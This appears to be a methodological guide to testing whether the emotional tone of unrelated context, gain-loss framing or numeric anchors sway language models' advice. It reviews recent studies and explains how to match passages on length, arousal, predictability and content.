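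Designers can first write out every outcome in both versions. They can also explain why the number is what it is. Mandel reports that when readers learned there were only 200 vaccines, most understood "200 saved" as a maximum, and that other researchers found no framing effect with this explanation. Finally, designers can ask readers, human or model, what they took the options to mean, after they have chosen so that the question cannot influence the choice.

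None of these remedies fully answers Sher and McKenzie's objection, because someone still chose to write "die" instead of "saved", and that choice can convey information. The researcher could state in the prompt that a coin toss decided the wording. In principle, the choice would then convey nothing, but the prompt would also look like an experiment.

### Gain-loss wording and language models

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a very large framing difference. The study gave two versions of a survival vote to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

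Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but a reader has to fill in several gaps to make them so. The first version includes a guarantee that anyone who chooses A will survive and a warning that those who choose B will die if fewer than half of people choose B, but it leaves out what happens to B-choosers otherwise. In the second version, B-choosers die if more than half of people choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. It has no explicit guarantee that A-choosers survive when A has the majority, and it doesn't cover an exact tie. Only the first version specifies that every living human must choose.

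The payoffs match if we fill the gaps in the prompts in the obvious way. But one version draws attention to a way to be safe and the other to a way for everyone to be safe, so the pair is closer to stressing different facts than to swapping "saved" for "die". The 64.5-point difference is good evidence that wording can greatly change a model's choice, but much weaker evidence that models treat equivalent options differently. A cleaner test would state in both prompts what happens to both groups under every result.

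The models also declined or gave no clear choice more often with the second version, in 166 of 1,640 trials (10.1%) compared with 98 of 1,640 (6.0%) with the first. Wang and Zhang counted these as "not B". Among trials with a clear choice, the share choosing B rose from 4.5% to 76.5%, so their headline figure slightly understates the shift. Even if every refusal in the first version were counted as B, the gap would still be over 58 points. Refusals matter more in some model families. Claude models made no clear choice in 70 of 280 trials with the first version and 80 of 280 with the second, and in the rest they always chose A with the first version and B with the second. For DeepSeek's models, the share choosing B rose only from 25% to 35%.

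Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, stayed closer to the disease problem and asked whether more information weakens the effect. Each of their four scenarios put 600 units at risk, such as people or hectares of forest. The safe option kept a third of them, and the gamble kept all or none. Seven cards gave further details, such as cost, reliability and the worst case. Before each choice, the researchers let the model read either none of these cards or up to two, three or four. Six older models, all answering without a reasoning trace, made 11,519 choices. The table shows the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

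| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so that figure had almost no room to rise. Under loss wording, the cards gave them reasons to abandon the gamble. The gap would therefore shrink even if the models remained just as sensitive to the wording, so a smaller gap doesn't establish that information protects most models from framing. Chandramouli and Gernand point this out and suggest a test with cards balanced between the options. They also note that the prompt format changed between no cards and two, which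 may account for part of the drop.

Giving both versions the same extra facts is not enough to keep a comparison fair. If the facts strongly favour one answer, they can hide an effect of tone by pushing every score towards the same end of the scale. For example, if a question says that a bakery's old software is about to stop working, the model should recommend replacing it whichever concert the context describes.

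The study's mirrored scenarios are worth copying. The original four scenarios always presented the outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses, so topic and wording changed together. Chandramouli and Gernand added a version of each with the opposite wording. When models could open cards, nearly all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in deaths. In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs (73.3%) and GPT-4o in 59 (65.6%), compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the famous disease problem or reacted to the mention of death. Mandel's objection also applies, because the original wording mentions only the 200 people saved and the mirrored version only the 400 who die.

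#### Models that reason first

Reasoning models seem to be much less sensitive to whether a choice is worded in terms of gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand cite an experiment by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. A likely explanation is that a model that works through the arithmetic gets an average of 200 survivors in either version.

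Wang and Zhang's data only partly fit this. Between the two versions, the share of responses choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% among those without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25.4% among those with it. The second rise is far smaller but not negligible. The two groups add up to the full set of trials, so Wang and Zhang sorted responses by whether they showed reasoning rather than testing the same models with reasoning on and off. Because the prompts are not strictly equivalent, careful reasoning would not necessarily close the gap.

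The bakery question has no expected value to calculate, so a model that isn't swayed by the wording of the disease problem could still respond to the tone of a concert. Advice may be more vulnerable to wording in general. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), who stated the same probability as a gain or a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. Across seven models, this changed the category of the recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of the changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

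### Anchors that may be the only clue

Anchoring studies have the same problem with numbers. Suppose somebody asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asks for an estimate. A person with no idea might reasonably assume that the questioner picked a number near the true one.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used 60 questions of this kind. They asked each model every question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one, and measured the pull of the numbers with an index:

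anchor index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If the anchors are 500 and 2,500 and the median answers are 900 and 1,700 (invented figures), the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. One way to interpret this is to imagine a model that averages the anchor with its own guess:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own guess

Its own guess is the same after both anchors and cancels in the subtraction, so the index equals w, the weight on the anchor. A weight of 0.4 is too much for a model that knows the answer. It may be quite sensible for one that knows nothing and takes the number as a hint. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose answers the models did not know, which prevents recall from memory but also makes the hint more valuable. Their results therefore show that models use the numbers, and leave open whether they should.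 (Whether the quantity is a known or an invented one matters to the choice of questions too.)

The usual remedy is to use a number that is obviously irrelevant. In another 40 questions, Huang and colleagues put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o met their criteria for anchoring on 36.7% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 12.8% of those with an irrelevant number. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before answering, the rates were 33.3% and 5.0%. We would expect this if the better models treated a questioner's number as a clue and a slot machine's as irrelevant. A very small Llama model showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 47.7% and 67.5%.

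The two sets of figures come from different measures, though. For the slot-machine questions, Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the extra sentence and measured the size of any change, regardless of direction. A model that became erratic after an irrelevant sentence could meet the criteria without its answers moving towards 114. Comparing "stopped on 14" with "stopped on 114" would be a better test, because both versions would include the extra sentence.

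*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) comes closer to that design. Its prompts describe a roulette wheel that lands on 10 or 65, then ask about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's average estimate from the probabilities it gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and used similar questions about other groups of countries for the main analysis. The higher number mostly raised the estimates of six small open models, but by very different amounts. The wheel shows that the number is random, but the next sentence asks whether the true figure is larger or smaller than that number, which again partly implies that the number is relevant. Some of the models, including GPT-2, are also so limited that they may simply favour numbers that have just appeared.

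At the other extreme, the question can contain everything needed to answer it. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 short problems in which a model compares two people's totals, such as hours spent on repairs, and answers "more", "less" or "equal". They added one of those words to the prompt, either in a direct question or in a remark that one person often spends more. Such a remark would be weak evidence if the totals were unknown, but the model has the figures and should ignore it. Even so, the models' wrong answers shifted towards the added word. With "equal" in the prompt, one or more models answered "equal" in up to 94% of the problems where that was wrong, an error they rarely made without the cue. The models made fewer of these errors when they could reason freely before answering.

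If a prompt asks for open-ended advice about a bakery but includes no costs, complaints or staff numbers, the mood of the passage may be the only thing in the prompt that favors one answer over another. A researcher who wants to call the mood's effect a bias should give the model enough facts to reach a view without relying on the mood.

### Deciding whether a passage is evidence

The researcher should judge how relevant a passage is before collecting any answers. After seeing an interesting effect, they may be tempted to call the passage that produced it irrelevant. The following steps are one way to do this early judging.

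1. Reduce each passage to a list of bare facts in flat language. Include anything a reader could easily infer, such as a half-empty hall meaning that people in the town are short of money.
2. Show the good and bad lists side by side to several people who know the subject of the target question, such as accountants who work with small shops. They should not have seen the model's answers.
3. Ask how far the advice *should* differ between the two lists, on the same 0 to 100 scale. Asking for their own advice after each list would be less useful, because a gloomy story might affect them too.
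4. Ask what a user's decision to include the passage would suggest. Someone who brings up a failed concert just before asking about software might be hinting that they can't face another disruption.
5. Compare the justified difference with the smallest direction effect that would matter to the study.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what the raters might conclude. The table uses the adviser who starts at 60%, and all its numbers are invented.

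| Pair of passages | Likelihood ratios (good, bad) | Justified chance of success | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert in fine weather or rain | 1 and 1 | 60.0% and 60.0% | 0 points | Irrelevant |
| Concert with a new sound system that works or fails | 1.1 and 1/1.1 | 62.3% and 57.7% | 4.6 points | Weakly relevant |
| Another bakery's software change | 2 and 1/2 | 75.0% and 42.9% | 32.1 points | Evidence |

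The sound system is a borderline case because new equipment that fails on the night is a faint reminder that new technology can fail. An accountant might reasonably put the justified difference at zero. A score for the advice also depends on costs, not just the chance of success, so the raters' own figures should replace the ones used here.

If a passage is irrelevant, the researcher can interpret the direction effect as an unjustified influence, provided the passage passes the checks on content and wording described earlier. If the passage is weakly relevant, the effect must be clearly larger than the justified difference to support that interpretation. For example, if the sound-system concerts produce a 10-point effect, 8 points remain unexplained if the raters considered a 2-point difference justified, but only 2 remain if they considered 8 points justified. Rewriting the passage to make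 it irrelevant is often simpler, for example by moving the concert to another town or blaming the weather.

A passage that counts as evidence can still be useful if the researcher keeps the facts fixed and changes only the language. Both versions could report that the other bakery saved five hours a week and lost 40 invoices in the first month, with the owner sounding delighted in one and dismayed in the other. Sher and McKenzie's objection still applies, because the owner's delight is itself a sign that the software is good. The researcher can weaken that inference by giving the mood an unrelated cause. The dismayed owner, for example, could have just come home from a bad school concert.

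## Writing and checking the matched passages

Once the researcher has established that details about a concert give the model no useful information about accounting software, they can write the concert passages. The easiest way to keep the versions comparable is to write the neutral one first, then change as little of it as possible to make the positive and negative ones.

1. Fix the topic, the people, the place and the facts that every version will share.
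2. Write the neutral passage.
3. Change only the outcome, once for the better and once for the worse.
4. Measure everything that should be equal, and edit until the differences are small enough.
5. Have people and models rate the passages.
6. Do the same for other topics, because one concert can't represent good and bad news in general.

The table shows shortened concert passages, one sentence to a row. Bold marks the words that differ from the neutral version.

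| Neutral | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| The school held its spring concert on Thursday. | The school held its spring concert on Thursday. | The school held its spring concert on Thursday. |
| At seven o'clock the hall was fairly busy. | At seven o'clock the hall was **nearly full**. | At seven o'clock the hall was **half empty**. |
| The new sound system stood beside the stage. | The new sound system **worked during every song**. | The new sound system **failed during every song**. |
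| After the last song the parents started to leave. | After the last song the parents **stayed** to **applaud**. | **Before** the last song the parents started to leave. |

Each version has 33 words, four sentences and 44 syllables. The positive and negative versions differ in six words, or 18%, and this small difference also makes the paraphrase baseline easier to build. The neutral concert described earlier used the school's old sound system, but all three versions here use a new one so that the system's age doesn't vary between them.

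The match is still imperfect. "Half" gives a rough amount, while "nearly" and "fairly" are vague. The neutral version leaves out whether the sound system worked. A more serious problem is that readers may well find the positive version weaker than the negative one, because people expect a sound system to work but don't expect it to fail during every song. The full 150-word version has room to correct this, for example by adding that the new speakers made a quiet child's solo audible in the back row.

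### What to match

| Property | How to check it | A mismatch to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count tokens with each model's own tokenizer | The bad concert needs an extra sentence to explain the fault |
| Sentences | Count them | Short, broken sentences only in the bad version |
| Reading difficulty | Use a readability formula | "Applauded" against "expressed their dissatisfaction" |
| Person and tense | Read the versions side by side | "I left early" against "the parents stayed" |
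| Names and numbers | List them | $9,000 raised against $200 |
| Certainty | Search for words such as "perhaps" and "clearly" | "The speakers worked" against "the speakers seemed to fail" |
| Instructions and lessons | Look for advice, orders and morals | "Never buy cheap equipment" only in the bad version |
| Arousal | Collect ratings | A jubilant success against a dull failure |
| Predictability | Average the surprisal | Common phrases in one version and odd ones in the other |

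Models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Two passages with the same number of words can therefore have equal token counts for one model but not for another, so a study of four models needs four sets of counts. If the context is a conversation, the passages should also have the same number of turns, as they do in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*.

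One widely used readability measure, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

All three short passages come out at 3.4. The formula knows nothing about meaning, so it can't replace reading the passages aloud.

Grammatical person matters because a sad story told as "I" looks like a message from a sad user, and the model may respond gently. Certainty matters because it may change a passage's effect even when valence is equal, as with fear and anger, which are both negative but differ in certainty. If the passage about the good concert is definite and the one about the bad concert is full of "perhaps", the study compares certainty as well as tone.

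Another difference to check for is pressure on the model. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* compares neutral, supportive and threatening prompts that are meant to contain the same facts. But a threat also gives the model a reason to comply, unlike an account of a bad concert.

#### Arousal

Researchers often match length but overlook arousal. *The Elephant in the Room*, a review of 116 studies of how the brain processes figurative language, found that 86 controlled for length, 25 for valence and only seven for arousal.

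Positive, negative and neutral passages rarely match in arousal unless they are written to. In *IDEST*, a database of short emotional texts, both positive and negative texts tended to be more arousing than neutral ones. A neutral passage about a concert will probably be calmer than the positive and negative versions, so the common shift may partly be an effect of arousal. Negative material also tends to be more arousing than positive material, which affects the direction effect. *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights* reports this difference in 42 people's ratings of 40 short emotional texts and matching pictures, and the *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* shows it for single words.

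Careful selection can nearly eliminate the correlation between valence and arousal. For *Emotional reactivity and perspective-taking in individuals with and without severe depressive symptoms*, researchers divided words into 25 groups, one for each combination of five levels of valence and five of arousal, and drew six words from each. Valence and arousal were almost uncorrelated (−0.05) across the resulting 150 words. A writer of passages can do something similar by including both calm and agitated versions of successes and failures. In the calm versions of the concert passage, parents might chat contentedly after a success or sit in silence after a failure. In the agitated versions, they might cheer after a success or shout after a failure.

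#### Predictability

In the same set of 150 words, the more positive words also tended to be more common (a correlation of 0.31). Positive passages may therefore be more predictable than negative ones, even when their lengths are equal. The usual measure is *surprisal*:

surprisal of a token = −log₂ P(token | all the text before it)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. Averaging surprisal over the tokens gives one figure for the passage. An open model can supply the probabilities for all the passages. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) recommend the minicons software library for this in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*.

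Trott and colleagues were writing about experiments on people, who usually take longer to read less predictable text. It's unclear how much a passage's predictability affects a model's later advice, but the check takes little effort. Trott and colleagues warn that a perfect match is often impossible, and that keeping only the passages that match may leave an unrepresentative set. If equally predictable accounts of bad concerts are all strangely bland, it's better to accept a difference in surprisal and adjust for it in the analysis. Adjustment helps when predictability could have produced a false effect, but they think matching works better when predictability might be hiding a real one.

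### Passages rewritten by a model

Asking a language model to "make this story sad" is faster than writing dozens of passages by hand, but the model will usually change more than the story's emotional tone.

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. When the prompt simply asked for an improved story, each of the 13 style features he measured shifted in the same direction across all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while words became 8.5% longer and the density of emotion words rose by 14%. The rewritten stories were also more predictable, as measured with GPT-2, an older model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini cut four or five sentences from the average story, while Claude added nine.

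Asking a model for light edits only partly helps. When van Nuenen asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, the average change shrank by 32%. The increase in emotion words roughly halved, but the models still removed almost as many first-person pronouns.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with expert feedback on each. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Students revising with the same feedback typically changed their use of each part of speech by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive language increased by 37 to 54% and negative language by 24 to 38%, so a rewritten passage could easily be both more positive and more negative than the original. One edit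 meant to correct only grammar removed a "perhaps" and reversed a comparison of costs and benefits.

These changes vary too much to correct with a fixed adjustment. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that models shortened most collections of arguments by an average of 5% to 37% but lengthened one by 40%. Rewriting made the English arguments less positive and a set of German ones much more positive.

Suppose the researcher writes the good concert passage by hand and a model turns it into the bad one. The bad passage then differs both because the concert goes badly and because a model rewrote the text. If the bakery advice is more cautious after the bad passage, the cause could be longer words or a more formal style, and collecting more answers would not show whether it was.

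#### Rewriting both sides

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a remedy. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and want to know how much a property such as positive sentiment changes the score. Their method is to rewrite each text twice. A positive text becomes negative, and the negative text then becomes positive again. The comparison leaves the original out:

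single-rewrite estimate = score(original positive) − score(negative rewrite)

double-rewrite estimate = score(negative rewrite turned positive again) − score(negative rewrite)

Both texts in the second line have been through the model, so its habits should affect both and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating how a film review's first letter affects its score, an effect that should be zero. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote these reviews to begin with a consonant, and corrected the spelling without being asked. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −2.0, entirely because of the spelling, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate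 moved further from zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the model's accidental changes follow the same pattern whichever way it is rewriting, and that those changes have the same effect on the score for positive and negative texts. The first assumption could fail for the concert passages if the model adds exclamation marks to good news and long explanations to bad news, so researchers still need to measure the results after rewriting twice.

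A simpler variant for the bakery study is to write the neutral passage by hand and have one model produce all three versions from it, using instructions that differ only in the outcome they ask for. The model rewrites the neutral passage too, with an instruction to keep what happens the same, so that each version has been rewritten exactly once.

The instruction should name the events and not the mood. For example, "The sound system fails during every song; change nothing else" leaves the model less to make up. Reber and colleagues instead used the prompt "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", where {W} stood for positive or negative sentiment. When the text was neutral, GPT-4o had no sentiment to adjust, and it turned a question about folding clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Other rewrites changed the facts. A list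 of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do became a list of what it "is unable to" do, and its score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. That drop may have little to do with negative sentiment, since a reward model should give a false answer a lower score.

### Sharing one neutral baseline

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used the three-version design on a larger scale, with 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Each positive prompt shared a neutral baseline with a negative one. In one set, a student has just been accepted into a dream PhD programme, rejected from it, or sent an email about it. Because the baseline is shared, differences in neutral wording can't explain a difference between the effects of good and bad news.

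Venkatesh scored three small open models on how much more likely they were to start a reply with words such as "congratulations" and "happy" than with words such as "noted" and "sorry". A set of prompts counted as a "flip" if the positive prompt raised this score above the baseline and the negative prompt lowered it below the baseline. The flip rate was 69% for Llama-3.2-1B, 80% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% for Qwen2.5-3B.

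Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, which seems too high. A flip requires a correct result for both prompts, so a model that responded at random to each would flip 25% of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would tend to move the same way for both prompts and flip even less often. The rates are therefore further above chance than a 50% baseline implies, but they add little to the separate results for positive and negative prompts. The Llama model moved in the right direction for 79% of positive prompts and 88% of negative ones, and multiplying these gives 70%, almost exactly its flip rate. The same multiplication gives 79% and 85% for the Qwen models.

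The published examples show that a shared baseline is easy to get wrong. The neutral prompt in a set about work is "My contract renewal came through this week", which is good news. In the negative prompt, the contract was not renewed, which contradicts the baseline, while the positive prompt only adds a pay rise. Another baseline, about completing a long hike, is paired with a negative prompt about regaining lost weight, which changes the topic as well as the tone. The prompts also differ in length. The good biopsy result is seven words long and the bad one is 11. Venkatesh added padding tokens to the shorter prompts, which equalises the length of the input but not the amount of information in it.

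Venkatesh's main claim is that the models process bad news in their early layers and good news in later ones, and that only valence can explain the difference because everything else is fixed. The examples don't support the claim that everything else is fixed. Venkatesh also mentions a simpler possibility, that words like "rejected" are easier to recognise than signs of good news. A researcher who copies the design should check that both outcomes could still follow from every baseline. An email about a PhD programme works because it could bring good or bad news, but a contract renewal that "came through" is already good news.

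### Emotional stories without emotion words

Words such as "rejected" raise a wider problem. If a passage contains "miserable" or "furious", a model may respond to the word and not to the situation. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, built a set of 480 short texts to separate the two. It has four parts:

- 192 emotional stories, with four for every combination of eight emotions (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance) and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. No story names its emotion or uses a close synonym.
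- 192 neutral stories, each matched to one emotional story in characters, setting, approximate length and structure.
- 48 moderate stories, with lower stakes.
- 48 vivid but unemotional texts, about subjects such as a lathe cutting brass or a ship navigating coastal waters.

The vivid texts control for detail. Emotional stories tend to contain more of it than neutral passages, so a model might respond differently to the two because of the detail rather than the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), an earlier study with a smaller set, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of language models to tell emotional stories from neutral ones. The classifier gave the emotional stories a score of 0.999 and the vivid unemotional texts 0.04, so it was not simply detecting detail. The bakery study could use a lively description of how the school hall's heating works for the same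 purpose.

#### The three automatic checks

Keeman checked the larger set with three standard tools. VADER scores sentiment from a list of positive and negative words. The NRC lexicon links about 14,000 words to emotions. The third is a small neural network that was trained to recognise emotions and takes account of how words combine.

| Check | What it measures | Emotional stories | Matched neutral stories |
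|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | Negative word score | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| NRC lexicon | Share of words linked to emotions | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| Neural classifier | Estimated probability that the text is emotional | 0.439 | 0.236 |

VADER scores differed clearly between the two sets (p < 0.000000001). Keeman checked the 441 strongly positive or negative words responsible, and none of them named an emotion. They included "block", "clean", "death" and "died". VADER scores also matched the intended emotion poorly. The median score was slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing, and negative for amazement and admiration.

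The emotional stories had fewer emotion-linked words than the neutral ones, according to the NRC lexicon. The neural classifier scored the emotional stories as more emotional than the neutral ones, with the moderate stories in between at 0.287. But it identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, which is worse than random guessing among its seven categories. Its accuracy was 82.5% on a comparison set full of emotion words.

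These results support Keeman's narrower claim that a model that distinguishes the emotional stories from the neutral ones is not doing so by detecting words like "furious". It could still be detecting words like "died", and none of the three tools measures arousal, certainty or the facts of the story. Keeman wrote all the stories and was the only person who judged their intensity.

#### Does only the emotion differ?

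Keeman also makes the stronger claim that a neutral version is "the same scene with the affective valence stripped out". Readers can check this directly against the published example pair, in which a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund in both versions.

| Detail | Rage version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | Empty | Up 4% over the quarter |
| Transactions in nine months | Six withdrawals, each just under the reporting threshold | Six automatic deposits |
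| The brother | Signed for the withdrawals, then urged the father to save more | Co-signed the account and met the father for dinner |
| The papers | Thrown on the floor | Sorted on the table |
| The phone | Picked up, put down and picked up again | Used to check the account |
| Length | 82 words in eight sentences | 81 words in six sentences |

The two passages are almost the same length, but much else differs. In one, a father has lost his daughter's savings to a relative who hid the theft. In the neutral version, the father has a growing fund and a helpful brother, so it contains some mild good news. The neutral version also has longer sentences, averaging 13.5 words against about 10.

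Some of these differences are unavoidable, because stories without emotion words have to convey emotion through different events. One pair also isn't enough to judge how well the other 191 match. But it would be a mistake to use this pair before a question about money and attribute the result to anger, because a story about undetected theft is a sensible reason to recommend better accounting software. Anyone who uses the set should check each pair this way and choose stories whose changed facts are irrelevant to the target question.

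### Why "no significant difference" does not prove a match

Many papers support their matching with a sentence such as "the passages did not differ in length (p > 0.05)". Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, explain why this is poor evidence. They looked at papers published in *Brain & Language* from 2011 to early 2013 and found 86 that reported properties of their materials or participants that were known exactly. Of these, 58 (67%) ran a significance test on the known values, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as proof that the groups matched. The habit persists in the advice on predictability from Trott and colleagues, who also define "matched" as "not significantly different".

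The first objection is that a significance test uses a sample to learn about a larger population, which here would be all the concert stories that anyone could write. The researcher only needs to know about the stories the model will read, and can measure their lengths exactly.

The test also has little power with a small set. Suppose the negative passages in six pairs are longer than the positive ones by 2, 14, −5, 18, 3 and 16 tokens. The average difference is 8 tokens, but a paired t-test gives p = 0.09, so the passages would pass as matched for length at the usual 0.05 threshold. With a large set, trivial differences become significant. The emotional stories in AIPsy-Affect have more words that the NRC lexicon marks as negative (p = 0.0003), but Keeman points out that the difference is only four words in a thousand.

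Finally, the test doesn't show whether the difference in length could have changed the answers, which is what the researcher needs to know. An 8-token difference may be harmless whatever its p-value.

Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as closely as is reasonable, describing the remaining differences, including them in the final analysis and using larger samples. For each property, the description should give the average difference in ordinary units, the largest difference in any one pair and a standardised difference:

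standardised difference = (average of positive passages − average of negative passages) / standard deviation of the passages

If the passage lengths in the example have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, the standardised difference is −0.8, which is large by the usual convention. Reporting the largest difference within any single pair matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

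The researcher should set a tolerance for each property before writing the passages, and a small pilot can help. If adding ten dull tokens to the neutral concert passage doesn't change the bakery score, a tolerance of three tokens is safe. If it changes the score by 2 points, length needs a much closer match. The researcher should also decide in advance which properties to include in the final analysis. Otherwise they could keep trying combinations until they get the effect of tone they want.

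### Ratings and rules for discarding

Counting can't establish that readers find the good concert pleasant, so the passages need a *manipulation check*, which tests whether they differ in valence as intended and not in other ways. People should do at least part of this rating, under a few rules:

- Each rater reads only one version of each topic. Someone who has just read about the good concert may judge the bad one more harshly by comparison.
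- Valence and arousal are separate questions, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Both ask about the passage and not about the rater's own mood.
- Raters also answer how certain the events seem, who was to blame and whether the passage teaches a lesson. These questions can catch differences of the kind that separates fear from anger.
- At least 20 people rate each version, and the researcher reports the spread of ratings as well as the average.

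The spread of ratings is easy to neglect. In *From Abstract Symbols to Emotional (In-)Sights*, the average ratings came out in the intended order, but individual ratings within each category varied widely. An average of 3 could mean that every rater found a passage mildly sad, or that half found it very sad and the rest found it unremarkable.

Model ratings are cheaper and useful for screening early drafts. The models under test should also rate the final passages, because a particular model may not find a passage gloomy even when people do. Each model has to give these ratings in a separate conversation, since asking about tone just before the bakery question would draw attention to it. Collecting several ratings of each passage and comparing them with human ratings will show whether a model's ratings can be trusted. Word lists are a poor substitute, as VADER, a word-list tool, gave Keeman's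 grief stories a positive median score.

The table shows invented ratings for six pairs. The researcher has decided in advance that the positive version must score at least 6.5 for valence and the negative version at most 3.5, and that the two versions may differ by at most 0.5 in arousal and 3 tokens in length. Each difference is the positive version's value minus the negative version's.

| Topic | Valence (good, bad) | Arousal (good, bad) | Arousal difference | Token difference | Decision |
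|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School concert | 7.2, 2.9 | 4.8, 5.1 | −0.3 | 1 | Keep |
| Flower show | 7.0, 3.1 | 4.2, 4.6 | −0.4 | −2 | Keep |
| Coach trip | 6.9, 3.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 0.1 | 0 | Keep |
| Hockey match | 7.6, 2.8 | 7.1, 5.2 | 1.9 | 2 | Reject |
| Library talk | 6.8, 3.3 | 3.9, 4.3 | −0.4 | −1 | Keep |
| Family picnic | 7.1, 2.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | −0.3 | 3 | Keep |

The two versions of the hockey match have the right valence and length, but they differ in arousal because the good one ends with a last-minute winning goal and the bad one with a dull defeat. A significance test would not have detected this mismatch. The average arousal difference over the six pairs is only 0.1 (p = 0.8), because the hockey match cancels out small differences in the other direction. In the remaining pairs, the good versions are less arousing than the bad ones by 0.26 on average. Each of these pairs is within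 the tolerance, but the imbalance is in the usual direction, so arousal belongs in the final analysis.

The researcher can rewrite the hockey match as a comfortable win and a comfortable loss, then collect ratings from new people. If it fails again, the researcher drops all three versions, including the neutral one. These decisions have to be made before anyone sees the bakery advice, because a researcher who already knows that the hockey match spoils the result can always find a fault in it. The researcher should publish the rejected passages with the rest and give the reason for each rejection, so that readers can judge whether the remaining topics are an odd selection.

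## Choosing questions that the context could move

Even a perfectly matched pair of passages won't reveal an effect of context if the facts in the target question settle the answer. If the bakery's old software is about to stop working, for example, the advice will score close to 100 after either concert. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*, because the answers are already at the top of the scale. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom, for example when the new program costs more than the bakery earns.

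The problem starts well before the share of "yes" answers reaches 100%. Suppose a gloomy passage lowers the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.5, about the size of the gender effect that Yang and colleagues found in their biographies. How far the share falls depends on where it started.

| "Yes" after the neutral passage | "Yes" after the gloomy passage | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
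| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 |

The passage shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every row, but an experiment of ordinary size could easily detect the 12-point fall and miss the 0.6-point one.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, worded as either a gain or a loss. On the original task, Jev's share of certain choices fell only from 100% to 97% between the two wordings, a far smaller fall than Tversky and Kahneman found in people. On an edited version, Jev chose certainty in all 1,000 responses. Perhaps the wording has no influence on Jev, or perhaps Jev favours certainty so strongly that the wording cannot change its choice. A researcher could find out by improving the gamble's odds until Jev sometimes chooses each option, then testing the two wordings again.

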